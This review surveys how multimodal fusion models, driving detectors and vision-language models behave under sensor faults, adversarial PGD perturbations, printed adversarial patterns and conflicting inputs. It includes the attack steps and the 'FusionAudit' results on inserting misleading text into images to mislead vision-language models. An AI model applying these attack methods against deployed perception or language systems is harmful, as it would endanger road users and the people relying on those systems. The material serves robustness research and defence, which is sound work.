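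The explanation for TransFusion fits the data best. TransFusion chooses where to search for objects from the LiDAR scan alone, and of the five it has the lowest retention when beams or points are missing and the highest under all three camera faults. Yu and colleagues offer a related reason for the camera result: adding cameras raised its NDS by only 1.5 points, so it loses little when they fail.

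CMT turns both sources into one list of feature vectors, each marked with its position in space, and its training randomly hides one of the sources. Either design choice could explain its lead, but so could its larger input images. According to *MSC-Bench* (Hao, Liu and colleagues), a later benchmark that includes the same five detectors, CMT receives images of 1600 by 640 pixels, while none of the others gets more than 800 by 448. CMT also has a different image encoder, and changing the encoder alone can affect robustness. In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024), replacing the image encoder of one camera-only system raised the share of its score that it kept under corruption from 45% to 51%.

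SparseFusion runs separate detection branches for the two sensors before merging them, which should limit the spread of a fault. Its average retention is only 0.004 higher than that of BEVFusion, which simply joins the two sets of features, so the benefit of this design is small at best. On the spatial misalignment test, TransFusion does worse than BEVFusion and SparseFusion only slightly better, although Beemelmanns and colleagues consider BEVFusion particularly sensitive to misalignment because it relies on calibration early in the pipeline.

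DeepInteraction mixes the two sources early and weights them equally, so a fault in either could spread. But CMT also weights them equally and does best, as Beemelmanns and colleagues acknowledge. DeepInteraction's worst result, 0.583 in fog, may not come from its design. It kept 0.750 in MSC-Bench with fog at the same three visibilities, while the other four detectors came within two percentage points of their MultiCorrupt results. Even with the higher figure, DeepInteraction would remain last in MultiCorrupt.

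### When the LiDAR fails completely

Yu and colleagues removed the LiDAR input entirely, which MultiCorrupt never does, and tested three fusion detectors (PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion) on two driving datasets, nuScenes and Waymo. All three scored zero on both datasets, even though their cameras still worked. A camera-only detector, DETR3D, reached an mAP of 34.9 on nuScenes with the same kind of input.

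A subtler test shows the same dependence for single objects. LiDAR can miss a dark car in the rain because too little light returns. To simulate this, Yu and colleagues deleted all the LiDAR points on each object with a probability of one half and left the images unchanged. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6, and the other two detectors also lost about half of theirs. If about half the objects lose their points and the score halves, the cameras are making up for almost none of the missing LiDAR points.

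Yu and colleagues propose that when one source fails, a fusion system should do no worse than a system built for the other source alone. They argue that if it can't meet this standard, two separate detectors with a merging step would be better. But that design, known as late fusion, doesn't automatically meet the standard either. Gao and colleagues tested seven systems for detection, tracking and depth completion, including the late-fusion detector CLOCs. All seven scored zero without LiDAR, and CLOCs also scored zero without the camera. CLOCs relies on overlap between the two detectors' boxes, which is probably why it fails when one detector returns nothing. To address this, Gao and colleagues added a shortcut that passes confident LiDAR detections directly to the output.

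Training on the faults helps only partly. Yu and colleagues retrained MVX-Net on a mixture of clean and corrupted nuScenes data. Its average mAP rose from 44.3 to 49.1 under camera and calibration faults but fell from 26.4 to 24.6 under LiDAR faults. Its mAP on clean data also fell, from 61.0 to 59.4.

### Two faults at once

All these tests damage the input in one way at a time. MapBench, a benchmark by Hao, Wei and colleagues, combines camera and LiDAR failures. It tests networks that use a car's sensors to draw a high-definition map of lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings. In a camera crash, some of the six cameras stay dark. Frame loss drops frames at random. Incomplete echoes remove LiDAR readings, mostly on dark vehicles, and crosstalk adds false points caused by interference. The table gives the mAP of a fused system called MapTR.

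| | LiDAR intact | Incomplete echoes | Crosstalk | Fewer beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras intact | 62.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 | 39.6 |
| Some cameras crashed | 39.1 | 38.6 | 22.7 | 20.8 |
| Camera frames lost | 36.3 | 35.8 | 20.8 | 19.1 |

The effects of single faults don't reliably predict the effects of combined faults. If each fault independently removed its usual share of the score, the score would be 26.0 for a camera crash with crosstalk and 34.5 for a camera crash with incomplete echoes. The measured scores are 22.7 and 38.6, so the first pair does more harm than expected and the second does less.

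A second system, HIMap, scores 74.3 on clean data, almost 12 points more than MapTR. It stays ahead under crosstalk, with 58.3 against 41.5, but when some cameras crash it falls to 28.3 while MapTR keeps 39.1. Unlike the reversal caused by a ratio, this one is real, because HIMap performs worse than MapTR when cameras fail.

MSC-Bench extends the combinations to object detection. It has 16 corruptions, six of which pair a camera failure with a LiDAR failure. Of the six detectors tested, CMT again kept the largest share of its NDS on average, at 67%. IS-Fusion, a newer detector with the highest clean score, kept 62%. The hardest pair was lost camera frames with fewer LiDAR beams, under which the detectors kept between 30 and 46%.

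Some of these figures should be treated with caution. BEVFusion's scores for combined failures match its scores for LiDAR failure alone almost to the second decimal place, although a camera crash alone lowers its score by 36%. SparseFusion scores a point higher with crashed cameras and fewer LiDAR beams than with fewer beams alone. The results for camera failures also conflict with earlier ones. TransFusion keeps 72% of its score in MSC-Bench whether two, four or five cameras crash, but Yu and colleagues measured 98% with five of six cameras missing on the same dataset. The number of missing cameras can't explain that gap, but the two benchmarks may represent a missing image differently, for example as a black picture or as no input.

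MSC-Bench also tests map-building systems under the same corruptions, and the task matters as much as the corruption. In snow, the detectors keep 72 to 83% of their score, but the map builders keep only 20 to 24% because snow hides road markings. With incomplete echoes, the detectors keep 45 to 74% and the map builders at least 82%, because this corruption affects vehicles, which the maps don't include. A severity level therefore describes how the input changes, but the harm also depends on what the system has to find.

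### When a damaged source is worse than none

One might expect a damaged source to be at least as useful as no source. The linear model of Kim and Ghosh, in which the error grows with the noise variance $\sigma^2$, shows why this can fail. Suppose source $i$ goes blank instead of noisy, so that the model receives zeros. If the components of the signal are independent, with mean zero and variance $v$, then $v$ takes the place of $\sigma^2$ in the error:

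$$v\left(\lVert\beta_i\rVert^2 + \lVert g_i\rVert^2\right).$$

The noisy source causes more error than the blank one when there is more noise than signal ($\sigma^2 > v$). A system that detects the blank can reduce the error further by taking the shared information from the other source. With the earlier weights of 1, 2 and 3, an even split and $v = 1$, noise of variance 4 in source 1 gives an error of 13. Blanking source 1 instead gives an error of 3.25, or 1 if the system compensates.

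Gao and colleagues saw this in MDANet, a network that uses a camera image to fill the gaps in a sparse LiDAR depth map. It kept 58% of its performance with no image but failed when they deleted half or three-quarters of the pixels at random. They suggest that the surviving pixels carried little useful information and interfered with the rest. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits the linear model.

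In MapBench, the effect of a LiDAR fault depends on how the system responds. MapTR scores 41.5 with intact cameras and crosstalk in the LiDAR, while a camera-only version scores 50.3, so a car that detected the crosstalk and switched to the camera-only network would gain almost nine points. The same switch would raise HIMap's score from 58.3 to 65.5. The fused networks can't disregard faulty LiDAR data, but they also depend on LiDAR too much to work without it. Cutting off the LiDAR while keeping the fused network would lower the scores to 20.4 for MapTR and 32.8 for HIMap, as measured with a single LiDAR point remaining.

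A MapBench result for HIMap would be an even more striking case, but the entry is too unreliable to use. It lists an mAP of 50.7 when all cameras are dark, far above the 28.3 when only some are. However, the text gives a drop of 68.9 points for the loss of all cameras, which would leave about 5. The three class scores listed beside the mAP also average 54.0 rather than 50.7.

The evidence on dirty lenses is mixed too. Yu and colleagues sprayed mud on a transparent film, photographed it on a camera lens and pasted the spots into driving images. They report that the dirt did more harm than missing cameras. MVX-Net's results support this when any one camera was missing, with an mAP of 45.8 to 55.2, compared with 45.5 for the dirt. But its mAP was only 17.5 when every camera except the front one was missing. It seems likely that the dirt was on all the cameras, in which case neither comparison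 is quite fair, because fewer cameras were missing than dirty.

### Tests without new labels

Corruptions leave the correct answer unchanged. A pedestrian in fog, for example, is still in the same place. Testers can therefore reuse the dataset's labels, but they are limited to scenes that someone has already recorded and labelled. Metamorphic testing partly removes that limit, because it checks a relation that must hold between the outputs for two related inputs instead of comparing an output with a label.

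Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, apply the idea in a tool called MultiTest, which inserts extra cars into recorded scenes. Let $D$ be the detector, $m$ a scene, $o$ the inserted car and $b_o$ its true box, which the tool knows because it placed the car. The relation is

$$D(m \text{ with } o) \approx D(m) \cup \{b_o\}.$$

After MultiTest adds a car to a scene, the detector should find that car and everything it found before. Missing any of them counts as an error. Requiring the boxes to match exactly would raise many false alarms, because they shift slightly whenever the input changes, so MultiTest uses average precision as a less strict criterion.

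The insertion has to be consistent in both sensors, and it takes several steps:

1. A segmentation network finds the road in the LiDAR scan, and the tool picks a position and heading there that don't collide with anything.
2. A simulated LiDAR with the settings of the real one traces its beams to the car's surface. The tool then deletes a few points and adds noise to the rest.
3. Graphics software renders the same car from the position of the real camera, and another network adjusts its colours to the scene.
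4. The tool removes whatever the new car would hide, in both the image and the scan. It excludes a car from scoring if more than 90% of it is hidden.

A search then looks for harmful positions, inserting up to three cars per scene and trying up to five positions for each. It keeps an insertion only if the added car increases a weighted count of missed cars, false detections and badly placed boxes, with more weight on misses and on errors close to the vehicle.

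Starting from 200 KITTI scenes, the search lowered the average precision of four 3D detectors, three of which fuse camera and LiDAR, by a mean of 22.8 points. Random positions lowered it by 8.9 points. The average number of missed objects rose from 72 to 108. These figures measure how well the tool finds errors, not how often a detector fails on the road, because the search discards scenes the detector handles well.

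Gao and colleagues also retrained the detectors with a fifth of the generated scenes and tested them on the rest. Average precision rose from about 69 to 86. The test scenes came from the same generator as the new training scenes, so part of the gain may come from the detectors having learned to recognize the inserted cars.

The MultiTest study checked consistency between the sensors by projecting each inserted car's LiDAR box into the image and measuring its overlap with the car's image box. The overlap averaged 0.82 for MultiTest but 0.01 for a combination of two older tools, one for images and one for LiDAR, because those tools placed the car in different positions. Errors found with such mismatched scenes would be weak evidence of a fault in fusion. Sixteen participants who ranked the scenes also preferred MultiTest's to those from three simpler methods, although only seven had more than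 two years of experience with autonomous driving.

### Comparing simulated weather with real weather

Rain and fog are harder to check because they change the whole scene. In their 2023 benchmark, Gao and colleagues trained networks to tell real rainy or foggy scenes from clear ones, using both camera and LiDAR data. When run on simulated scenes, the networks were 98.6% accurate for fog and 98.0% for rain. Gao and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal features in two dimensions, and the real and simulated scenes formed similar clusters. They concluded that simulated and real weather are highly similar.

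The check supports a weaker conclusion, because a network needs only one reliable clue, such as low contrast, to separate fog from clear air. Any simulation with that clue would pass, even if it got the false LiDAR points or the fading with distance wrong. The plots have a similar weakness because they use features that the network learned for this easy distinction.

A stricter test would train a network to tell simulated fog from real fog. If the network did no better than chance, the simulation would have no flaw that this network could find. But even a flaw it did find may be harmless if detectors don't react to it. For a robustness benchmark, the most relevant comparison is between a detector's loss in simulated fog and its loss in real fog of the same visibility.

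Single frames also can't show whether the weather changes realistically over time, which matters for systems that combine several scans. For some of its tests, MapBench corrupts each LiDAR scan independently before merging the scans. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the continuity a real fault would have. The merged input may then be easier for the system to handle than it would be under a real fault, because a region hidden in one scan can be visible in the next.

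## Can an optimised attack on one source defeat the whole system?

Simulated fog is the same for every detector, whatever its weaknesses. An attacker can instead use the model itself to find the change that harms it most. For a fusion model $f$ and a correct answer $y$, an attacker who controls only source 1 tries to solve

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_1+\delta, x_2, \dots, x_k),\, y\big).$$

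The loss $L$ measures how wrong the output is. The budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any single value in source 1 may change, for example 8 brightness levels out of 256, which a person would barely notice.

### Searching for the worst change

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start with no change, or a small random one, and run the model on all its sources.
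2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each value in source 1 whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget by trimming any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from the original.
5. Repeat, typically 10 to 40 times.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

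Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, use a small example to explain how such a change spreads. A fusion layer receives two image features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and three LiDAR features, and computes each fused feature $c_i$ as a weighted sum of all five. If the attack shifts $a_1$ by $\Delta$, the fused features become

$$c_i' = c_i + w_{i1}\Delta .$$

Every fused feature shifts if $a_1$ has any weight in it, and the later layers receive no separate copy of the LiDAR features to undo the shift.

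A linear example shows how small changes to one source can defeat the whole system. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its score is positive, and the image contributes 1 to the score and the LiDAR 1.5. The image has 10,000 values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of ±0.03 to every value mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.03. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change can shift it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, reducing the total from 2.5 to −0.5. The detector then misses the pedestrian even though the LiDAR still contributes 1.5, because nothing limits how negative the image's contribution can be. MMCert's guarantee doesn't cover such an attack, because PGD changes nearly every value.

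### Two intact sources against one

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three tasks with three sources each, so the intact sources always outnumbered the attacked one. In EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos, the model identifies the action from video frames, motion and sound. In KITTI, it finds objects from a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from two cameras. In MOSI, it predicts whether a film reviewer's opinion is positive from video, sound and text.

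The attacks used ten PGD steps and full knowledge of the model. For text, the attacker replaced one word per sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs for EPIC-Kitchens, average precision on moderately difficult cars for KITTI, and accuracy on a two-way choice for MOSI. "Standard fusion" joins the features from the three sources into one list. The last column gives the performance on clean inputs of a model trained only on the two sources that were not attacked.

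| Task | Attacked source | Standard fusion, clean | Standard fusion, attacked | Odd-one-out fusion, attacked | Other two sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | Video | 59.0 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| | Motion | 59.0 | 0.2 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| | Sound | 59.0 | 0.1 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| KITTI | Camera | 93.5 | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth | 93.5 | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth | 93.5 | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
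| MOSI | Sound | 79.8 | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 79.8 | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Standard fusion failed even though the intact sources contained most of the necessary information. On EPIC-Kitchens, two sources are enough to identify at least half the verbs correctly, but after an attack on any one source, the system identified almost none. On MOSI, changing one word per sentence reduced accuracy to below the 50% expected from guessing.

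Averaging the outputs of three separate models is closer to a vote, but it hardly helped. Verb accuracy under attack was still only 0.3 to 0.4%. The outputs have no upper limit, so one source can outweigh the other two in the average. The intact sources still had some influence. The correct verb stayed among the model's top five answers in 48 to 64% of clips, compared with 21 to 25% for standard fusion.

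The attacker doesn't need to know how the model fuses its sources. Yang and colleagues computed attacks on single-source classifiers they had built with the fusion model's encoder. These attacks also cut the fusion model's verb accuracy to between 0.5% and 1.5%.

### Training a network to find the odd one out

The defence that Yang and colleagues propose adds a network that compares the features from all the sources. For three sources it outputs four probabilities, one for each source being the inconsistent one and one for all of them being clean. The fusion layer has four matching branches. Branch $e_i$ leaves out source $i$, and the last branch uses everything. The layer then weights each branch by its probability $o_i$:

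$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i .$$

If the network is certain that someone has altered the sound, only the branch without sound counts.

During training, the algorithm runs PGD on each source in turn, against the complete model including its defence. It trains the new network to identify the attacked source, and trains the fusion layers to give the right answer despite the attack. It leaves the encoders unchanged, so on KITTI it trains only about 3% of the parameters.

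The attacker again had full knowledge of the defence. The defended models came within 1.5 to 7.8 points of the models trained without the attacked source. Performance on clean inputs rose slightly on EPIC-Kitchens and MOSI and fell from 93.5 to 90.6 for cars in KITTI. Yang and colleagues also adapted Kim and Ghosh's method of training with noise in a single source, replacing the noise with attacks. The adapted method reached only 20 to 25% on verbs and 4 to 9% on cars.

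The defence works best where the sources overlap. On KITTI, where each source alone is nearly enough for the task, the network correctly identified the attacked source in 94 to 98% of cases. On EPIC-Kitchens it did so in 73 to 89% of cases, and it wrongly detected an attack in a third of clean clips.

A control experiment with a random odd-one-out network confirms that detection matters, at least on EPIC-Kitchens, where verb accuracy under attack fell back to zero. On MOSI, though, the random network achieved more than half of the real one's improvement over standard fusion whichever source was attacked, and slightly outperformed it when the sound was attacked. Much of the improvement on MOSI must therefore come from training the fusion layers on attacked inputs.

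Yang and colleagues limit the method to three or more sources, since a mismatch between two doesn't reveal which one is wrong.

### Is fusion still safer than a single sensor?

A different team from MMCert's, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), reached a more favourable conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*. They trained four versions of the detector YOLOv4 on Waymo driving data. Without an attack, mAP was 0.322 with the camera alone, 0.238 with the LiDAR alone, 0.361 with early fusion and 0.350 with late fusion. Both fusion models did better than the camera-only model when the team attacked the camera image, and better than the LiDAR-only model when it attacked the LiDAR.

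These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who found fusion no better than a single-source model under the same attack on their harder tasks. Much of the conflict disappears on closer comparison:

- Attack strength differs. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 16 brightness levels on KITTI. Wang and colleagues used 2 for training and tested a range, and report that all their models do very badly under the strongest full-image attacks. When every score is close to zero, a comparison can't show an advantage for fusion.
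- The attacks pursue different goals. Wang and colleagues maximised the error in the position of the boxes. Yang and colleagues also attacked the detector's confidence that an object exists.
- Wang and colleagues moved individual LiDAR points in space, and the conversion to a depth map smooths out part of that change. Yang and colleagues altered the depth map directly.

Fusion may therefore reduce the damage from a weak attack but still fail under a strong one. The two studies disagree about when to fuse. Wang and colleagues found early fusion clearly more robust than late fusion under full-image attacks, but almost no difference under their other attacks. Yang and colleagues found late fusion more robust. On UCF-101, a set of action videos, attacking one of five frames cut accuracy from about 71% to 22.5% with early fusion but only from 73.5% to 67.0% with late fusion. The five frames show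 nearly the same thing, which may explain why averaging worked here but failed on EPIC-Kitchens. Neither study supports a general rule about early and late fusion.

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) criticised an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' study for attacking an adapted 2D detector rather than a purpose-built fusion model. They instead attacked AVOD, the 3D detector that Kim and Ghosh used, by changing only the camera image. The attack hid 94% of the vehicles that AVOD had detected. It could also make AVOD report vehicles that weren't there, with a success rate of 89%, although this required much larger changes to the image. AVOD normally relies mostly on LiDAR, but this didn't protect it from an attack on the camera image.

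Wang and colleagues later ran their own tests on AVOD and found it very vulnerable to attacks on either sensor, especially the LiDAR. But AVOD has no obvious single-sensor equivalent, so these tests can't show whether fusion made it safer. The claim that fusion helps is based on results from the YOLOv4 models.

### Protecting one sensor can expose the other

Park and colleagues found that training AVOD on fog, snow and other distortions reduced the success rate of their disappearance attack only from 94% to 92%. Training with Kim and Ghosh's loss function for single-source noise reduced it to 87%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked inputs, reduced it to 63% but also lowered performance on clean inputs.

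Adversarial training solves a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta L\big(f_\theta(x_1+\delta, x_2),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss under the change $\delta$, which is chosen to raise it. If only source 1 is attacked during training, nothing in this objective protects source 2. Wang and colleagues found that models trained against image attacks became more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks, and vice versa, which they call a cross-channel externality.

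Kim and Ghosh's linear model suggests a reason. Taking the shared information from source 2 instead of source 1 makes a model less sensitive to changes in source 1 but more sensitive to changes in source 2.

This may not be the whole explanation for the neural networks. Training against full-image attacks lowered the early-fusion model's clean mAP from 0.361 to 0.200, so it probably does poorly under LiDAR attacks partly because it is a worse detector in general. The training also made this model less robust to most image attacks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting to an unrealistically strong attacker. Their trained models drew oversized boxes, which contain the car but don't locate it well.

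Restricting the training attacks to the areas occupied by cars gave better results. With LiDAR attacks restricted in this way, the late-fusion model lost almost none of its robustness to image attacks.

Training against attacks on both sensors at once reduced the externality, but only modestly. The early-fusion model became somewhat more robust than the original to attacks on the full image or the full scan. The late-fusion model remained less robust than the original to image attacks, and all the jointly trained fusion models did worse than the originals when the LiDAR attack affected only the cars. AVOD benefited more from joint training, which greatly improved its resistance to image attacks and left it about as resistant to LiDAR attacks as LiDAR training alone did.

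### A printed pattern against an intact LiDAR

The attacks described so far edit stored data. A physical attack can instead place a printed pattern in the scene. This is harder because the pattern has to work from several distances and angles, but the attacker doesn't need access to the car's computer.

Cheng and colleagues tested such patterns on six fusion detectors and one camera-only detector, using selected nuScenes scenes. The first attack places the pattern on a target object to hide only that object. The second places it on the road to hide anything nearby. Neither attack changed the LiDAR data. The table gives the detector's confidence in the target for the first attack and mAP for the second.

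| Detector | Target's score, clean | Target's score, attacked | mAP, clean | mAP, pattern on road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.070 | 0.758 | 0.759 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.658 | 0.110 | 0.807 | 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 | 0.177 | 0.724 | 0.716 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.714 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.712 | 0.168 | 0.824 | 0.353 |
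| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.955 | 0.095 | 0.519 | 0.514 |

The pattern on the object worked against every detector. On average, the fusion detectors' confidence in the target fell by 79%, compared with 90% for the camera-only detector, so the LiDAR offered only a little protection. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

The pattern on the road affected only the two versions of BEVFusion. Cheng and colleagues had predicted this from maps of where each detector is sensitive to changes in the image. Most detectors are sensitive mainly at the objects, but BEVFusion is sensitive across the whole scene. Under this attack, the Peking University version had an mAP of 0.353, lower than the camera-only detector's 0.514. A fusion detector can therefore be less safe than a single-sensor one, even when both are attacked through the camera.

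Attacking a source can do great harm even if that source contributes little on clean data. On nuScenes as a whole, the Peking University detector reaches an mAP of 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.679 with cameras added. TransFusion kept over 98% of its score in MultiCorrupt when camera images went missing, but the attack pattern cut its confidence in the target by 89%. The pattern does more damage because it adds strong false evidence, rather than just removing evidence as missing images do. A test that removes a source therefore doesn't measure how far an attacker could mislead the system through it.

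To check whether a printed pattern works outside the computer, Cheng and colleagues photographed pedestrians on a closed road. They then replaced the front camera images in 30 nuScenes frames of similar layout with these photographs. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217 when the pattern was present. The LiDAR data still came from the original frames, so the experiment tested the printing and the camera but not a complete vehicle.

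### More inputs, more ways in

Byler, Bishoff and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gumby*, a report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, that additional inputs can improve predictions but also make more attacks possible. They link this to theory on how the success of attacks grows with the number of values in the input (its dimension), and study models that combine several bands of light.

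In Kim and Ghosh's linear model, the damage is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights on the values the attacker can reach. For weights of a given size, this sum grows with the number of those values, which suggests why dimension matters. An attacker who can reach two sources can do damage through both, and one who can attack only one at a time can still choose the weaker.

But adding a source also changes the weights. If the model relies less on the camera once it has a LiDAR, an attack on the camera does less damage. The two effects work against each other, and their balance depends on what the attacker can reach. Wang and colleagues measured mainly the second effect, because they compared fusion with a model that used only the attacked sensor. Compared with a LiDAR-only detector, a fusion detector has an additional weakness, because changes to the camera image can affect it.

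### Pixels and words in newer models

The driving and video models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier. Many current systems instead use a vision-language model, which combines an image with a text question. *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested 18 open-weight models of this kind and grouped them by how deeply they fuse images and text. In the oldest group, a small connector links a separate image encoder to a language model. Shallow-fusion models are trained on images and text together, but image information enters the language network only at the start. In deep-fusion models, image information enters at several layers or shares the whole network with the text.

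The attacks changed only the image, not the question. Three used PGD with 40 steps and a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255. One of these targeted the encoder's output, another the whole correct answer, and the third only the first token (a word or part of a word) at which the correct answer differs from a chosen wrong one. Two others inserted a wrong answer as visible text, one as a plain overlay and the other in a style that matches the image, such as a label in a chart. The table gives average success rates in per cent for questions the model had answered correctly before the attack.

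| | Connector only (4 models) | Shallow fusion (7) | Deep fusion (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the encoder | 45.2 | 40.7 | 16.5 |
| PGD on the whole answer | 69.0 | 54.2 | 39.8 |
| PGD on the deciding token | 88.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| Overlaid text | 26.5 | 20.9 | 13.2 |
| Text in matching style | 15.3 | 34.5 | 28.2 |
| At least one of the five | 97.0 | 88.4 | 75.6 |

Pixel changes were more successful than inserted text in every group. PGD, which makes these changes, requires access to the model's weights, but the changes are hard to see. Inserted text is visible, but the attacker doesn't need to compute gradients in the target model.

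The deep-fusion models reproduced the overlaid text in 81% of cases when asked to read it, but gave it as their answer to the actual question in only 12%. Matching the text to the style of the image roughly doubled the attack's success rate on these models. The images generally still contained the evidence needed for the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues used a black patch to cover the inserted text in 100 natural images where it had misled one model, and the model then answered correctly on 98 of them.

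Deep-fusion models were the most robust on average, but they are also newer and have different training data, so deep fusion may not be the cause. The choice of attack also affects which model looks safest. Gemma3-12B ranked second of the 18 models under PGD on the whole answer but seventh across all five attacks, and seven other models moved by at least three places.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find where in the language network the pixel attacks take effect. They reran the attacked image, replacing the network's internal values from the first layer up to a chosen depth with those from the clean image. At some depth, this restored the correct answer for 92% of successful attacks in the connector-only group, but only 26% in the deep-fusion group. They attribute the difference to image information that re-enters at later layers. The 26% figure is hard to interpret, though, because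 restoring every layer should reproduce at least the first token of the clean answer.

*FusionAudit* also differs from the earlier studies because its written question usually contains no evidence about the answer, so the model has no other source to use when the image is wrong. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, two intact sources contained enough information for many correct answers, but the model failed to use it. A comparable test would attack only the image and also supply the answer in a second source, such as a retrieved document.

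## What do models do when intact sources contradict each other?

Sources can contradict each other even when all of them are intact. Suppose a video shows a dog, the soundtrack is rain and a written description is about a piano. Each input is clear and complete, so checking any one of them alone finds nothing wrong. Noise such as grain, by contrast, is visible in the image itself. A contradiction also doesn't always indicate a fault, as the earlier example of sarcasm shows.

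Noise also leaves the right response unchanged. With a contradiction, the right response depends on how reliable the sources are and how much an error costs. Suppose two sources with independent errors give different answers, one of which must be right. If source 1 is normally right 95% of the time and source 2 80% of the time, the probability that source 1 is right in this case is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0.80} \approx 0.83 .$$

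Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points, and abstaining (declining to answer) scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. The system should therefore follow source 1 when $c = 4$, where the threshold is 0.80, but abstain when $c = 9$, where it is 0.90. With three equally reliable sources, an answer shared by two is usually right, but if all three differ, no answer has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

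### The same object in video, sound and text

In an ordinary film clip, the picture may reveal more than the soundtrack, so a model that follows the picture may be biased towards images or may be using the better evidence. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) introduces OMD-Bench, a test designed to remove this confound. It uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog, thunder and a ticking clock, that people can recognise from video, sound or text alone. Recognition rates were similar for all three, ranging from 93.1% to 95.2%.

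For each of the 255 questions, the model must recognise the object and recall a fact about it, such as which country first developed the car. The model chooses among the right answer, three answers that would be right for other objects, and an option to abstain. Al Nazi and colleagues replaced every possible combination of channels with randomly drawn material about other objects, giving eight versions of each question, from fully intact to fully replaced. Each version comes in two sets, one with real recordings and one with AI-generated video and sound, for a total of 4,080 test cases.

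The ten models tested range from VideoLLaMA2, released in June 2024, to Uni-MoE-2, released in November 2025, and include GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and two versions of Qwen3-Omni. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the generated set.

| Replaced channels | Intact channels | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Video, sound, text | 90.0% |
| Sound | Video, text | 89.3% |
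| Video | Sound, text | 83.9% |
| Text | Video, sound | 70.5% |
| Video and sound | Text | 79.6% |
| Sound and text | Video | 68.7% |
| Video and text | Sound | 36.4% |
| All three | None | 52.6% |

Replacing the text lowered scores by 19.5 points, replacing the video by 6.1 and replacing the sound by less than one. The models did better with only the text intact (79.6%) than with only the text replaced (70.5%). When only the text was replaced, the video and sound still agreed on the right object, so the models were not following the majority.

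The cause is less clear. People recognise all three channels equally well, but a model with a weak sound encoder may not recognise a bell that any person would. OMD-Bench never presents a channel without the other two, so it can't show whether a model fails to recognise a sound or recognises it but gives it little weight. Al Nazi and colleagues also acknowledge that their written descriptions may be richer than the recordings.

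### Measuring whether a model abstains at the right time

OMD-Bench also compares how often models and people abstain. Let $k$ be the number of replaced channels, $A_k$ the percentage of cases in which the model abstains, and $A_k^*$ the percentage in which human annotators judged abstention to be right. The abstention calibration error (ACE) is the average gap:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} \lvert A_k - A_k^* \rvert .$$

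On the generated set, Gemini 2.5 abstained in 1.2, 5.5, 20.0 and 59.6% of cases as $k$ rose from 0 to 3. Humans abstained in 0, 0, 1.2 and 97.6%. The gaps are 1.2, 5.5, 18.8 and 38.0 points, averaging about 15.9.

| | None replaced | One | Two | All three | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 97.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 | 21.1 |
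| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| A model that never abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.7 |

All ten models had ACE scores between 15.8 and 23.8, so the worst did barely better than a model that never abstains. The scores of Gemini 2.0 and VideoLLaMA2 differ by little more than a point, although Gemini 2.0 abstained too often when the evidence was sufficient and VideoLLaMA2 almost never abstained when every channel was wrong. Because ACE compares only percentages, a model could score zero while abstaining on the wrong questions.

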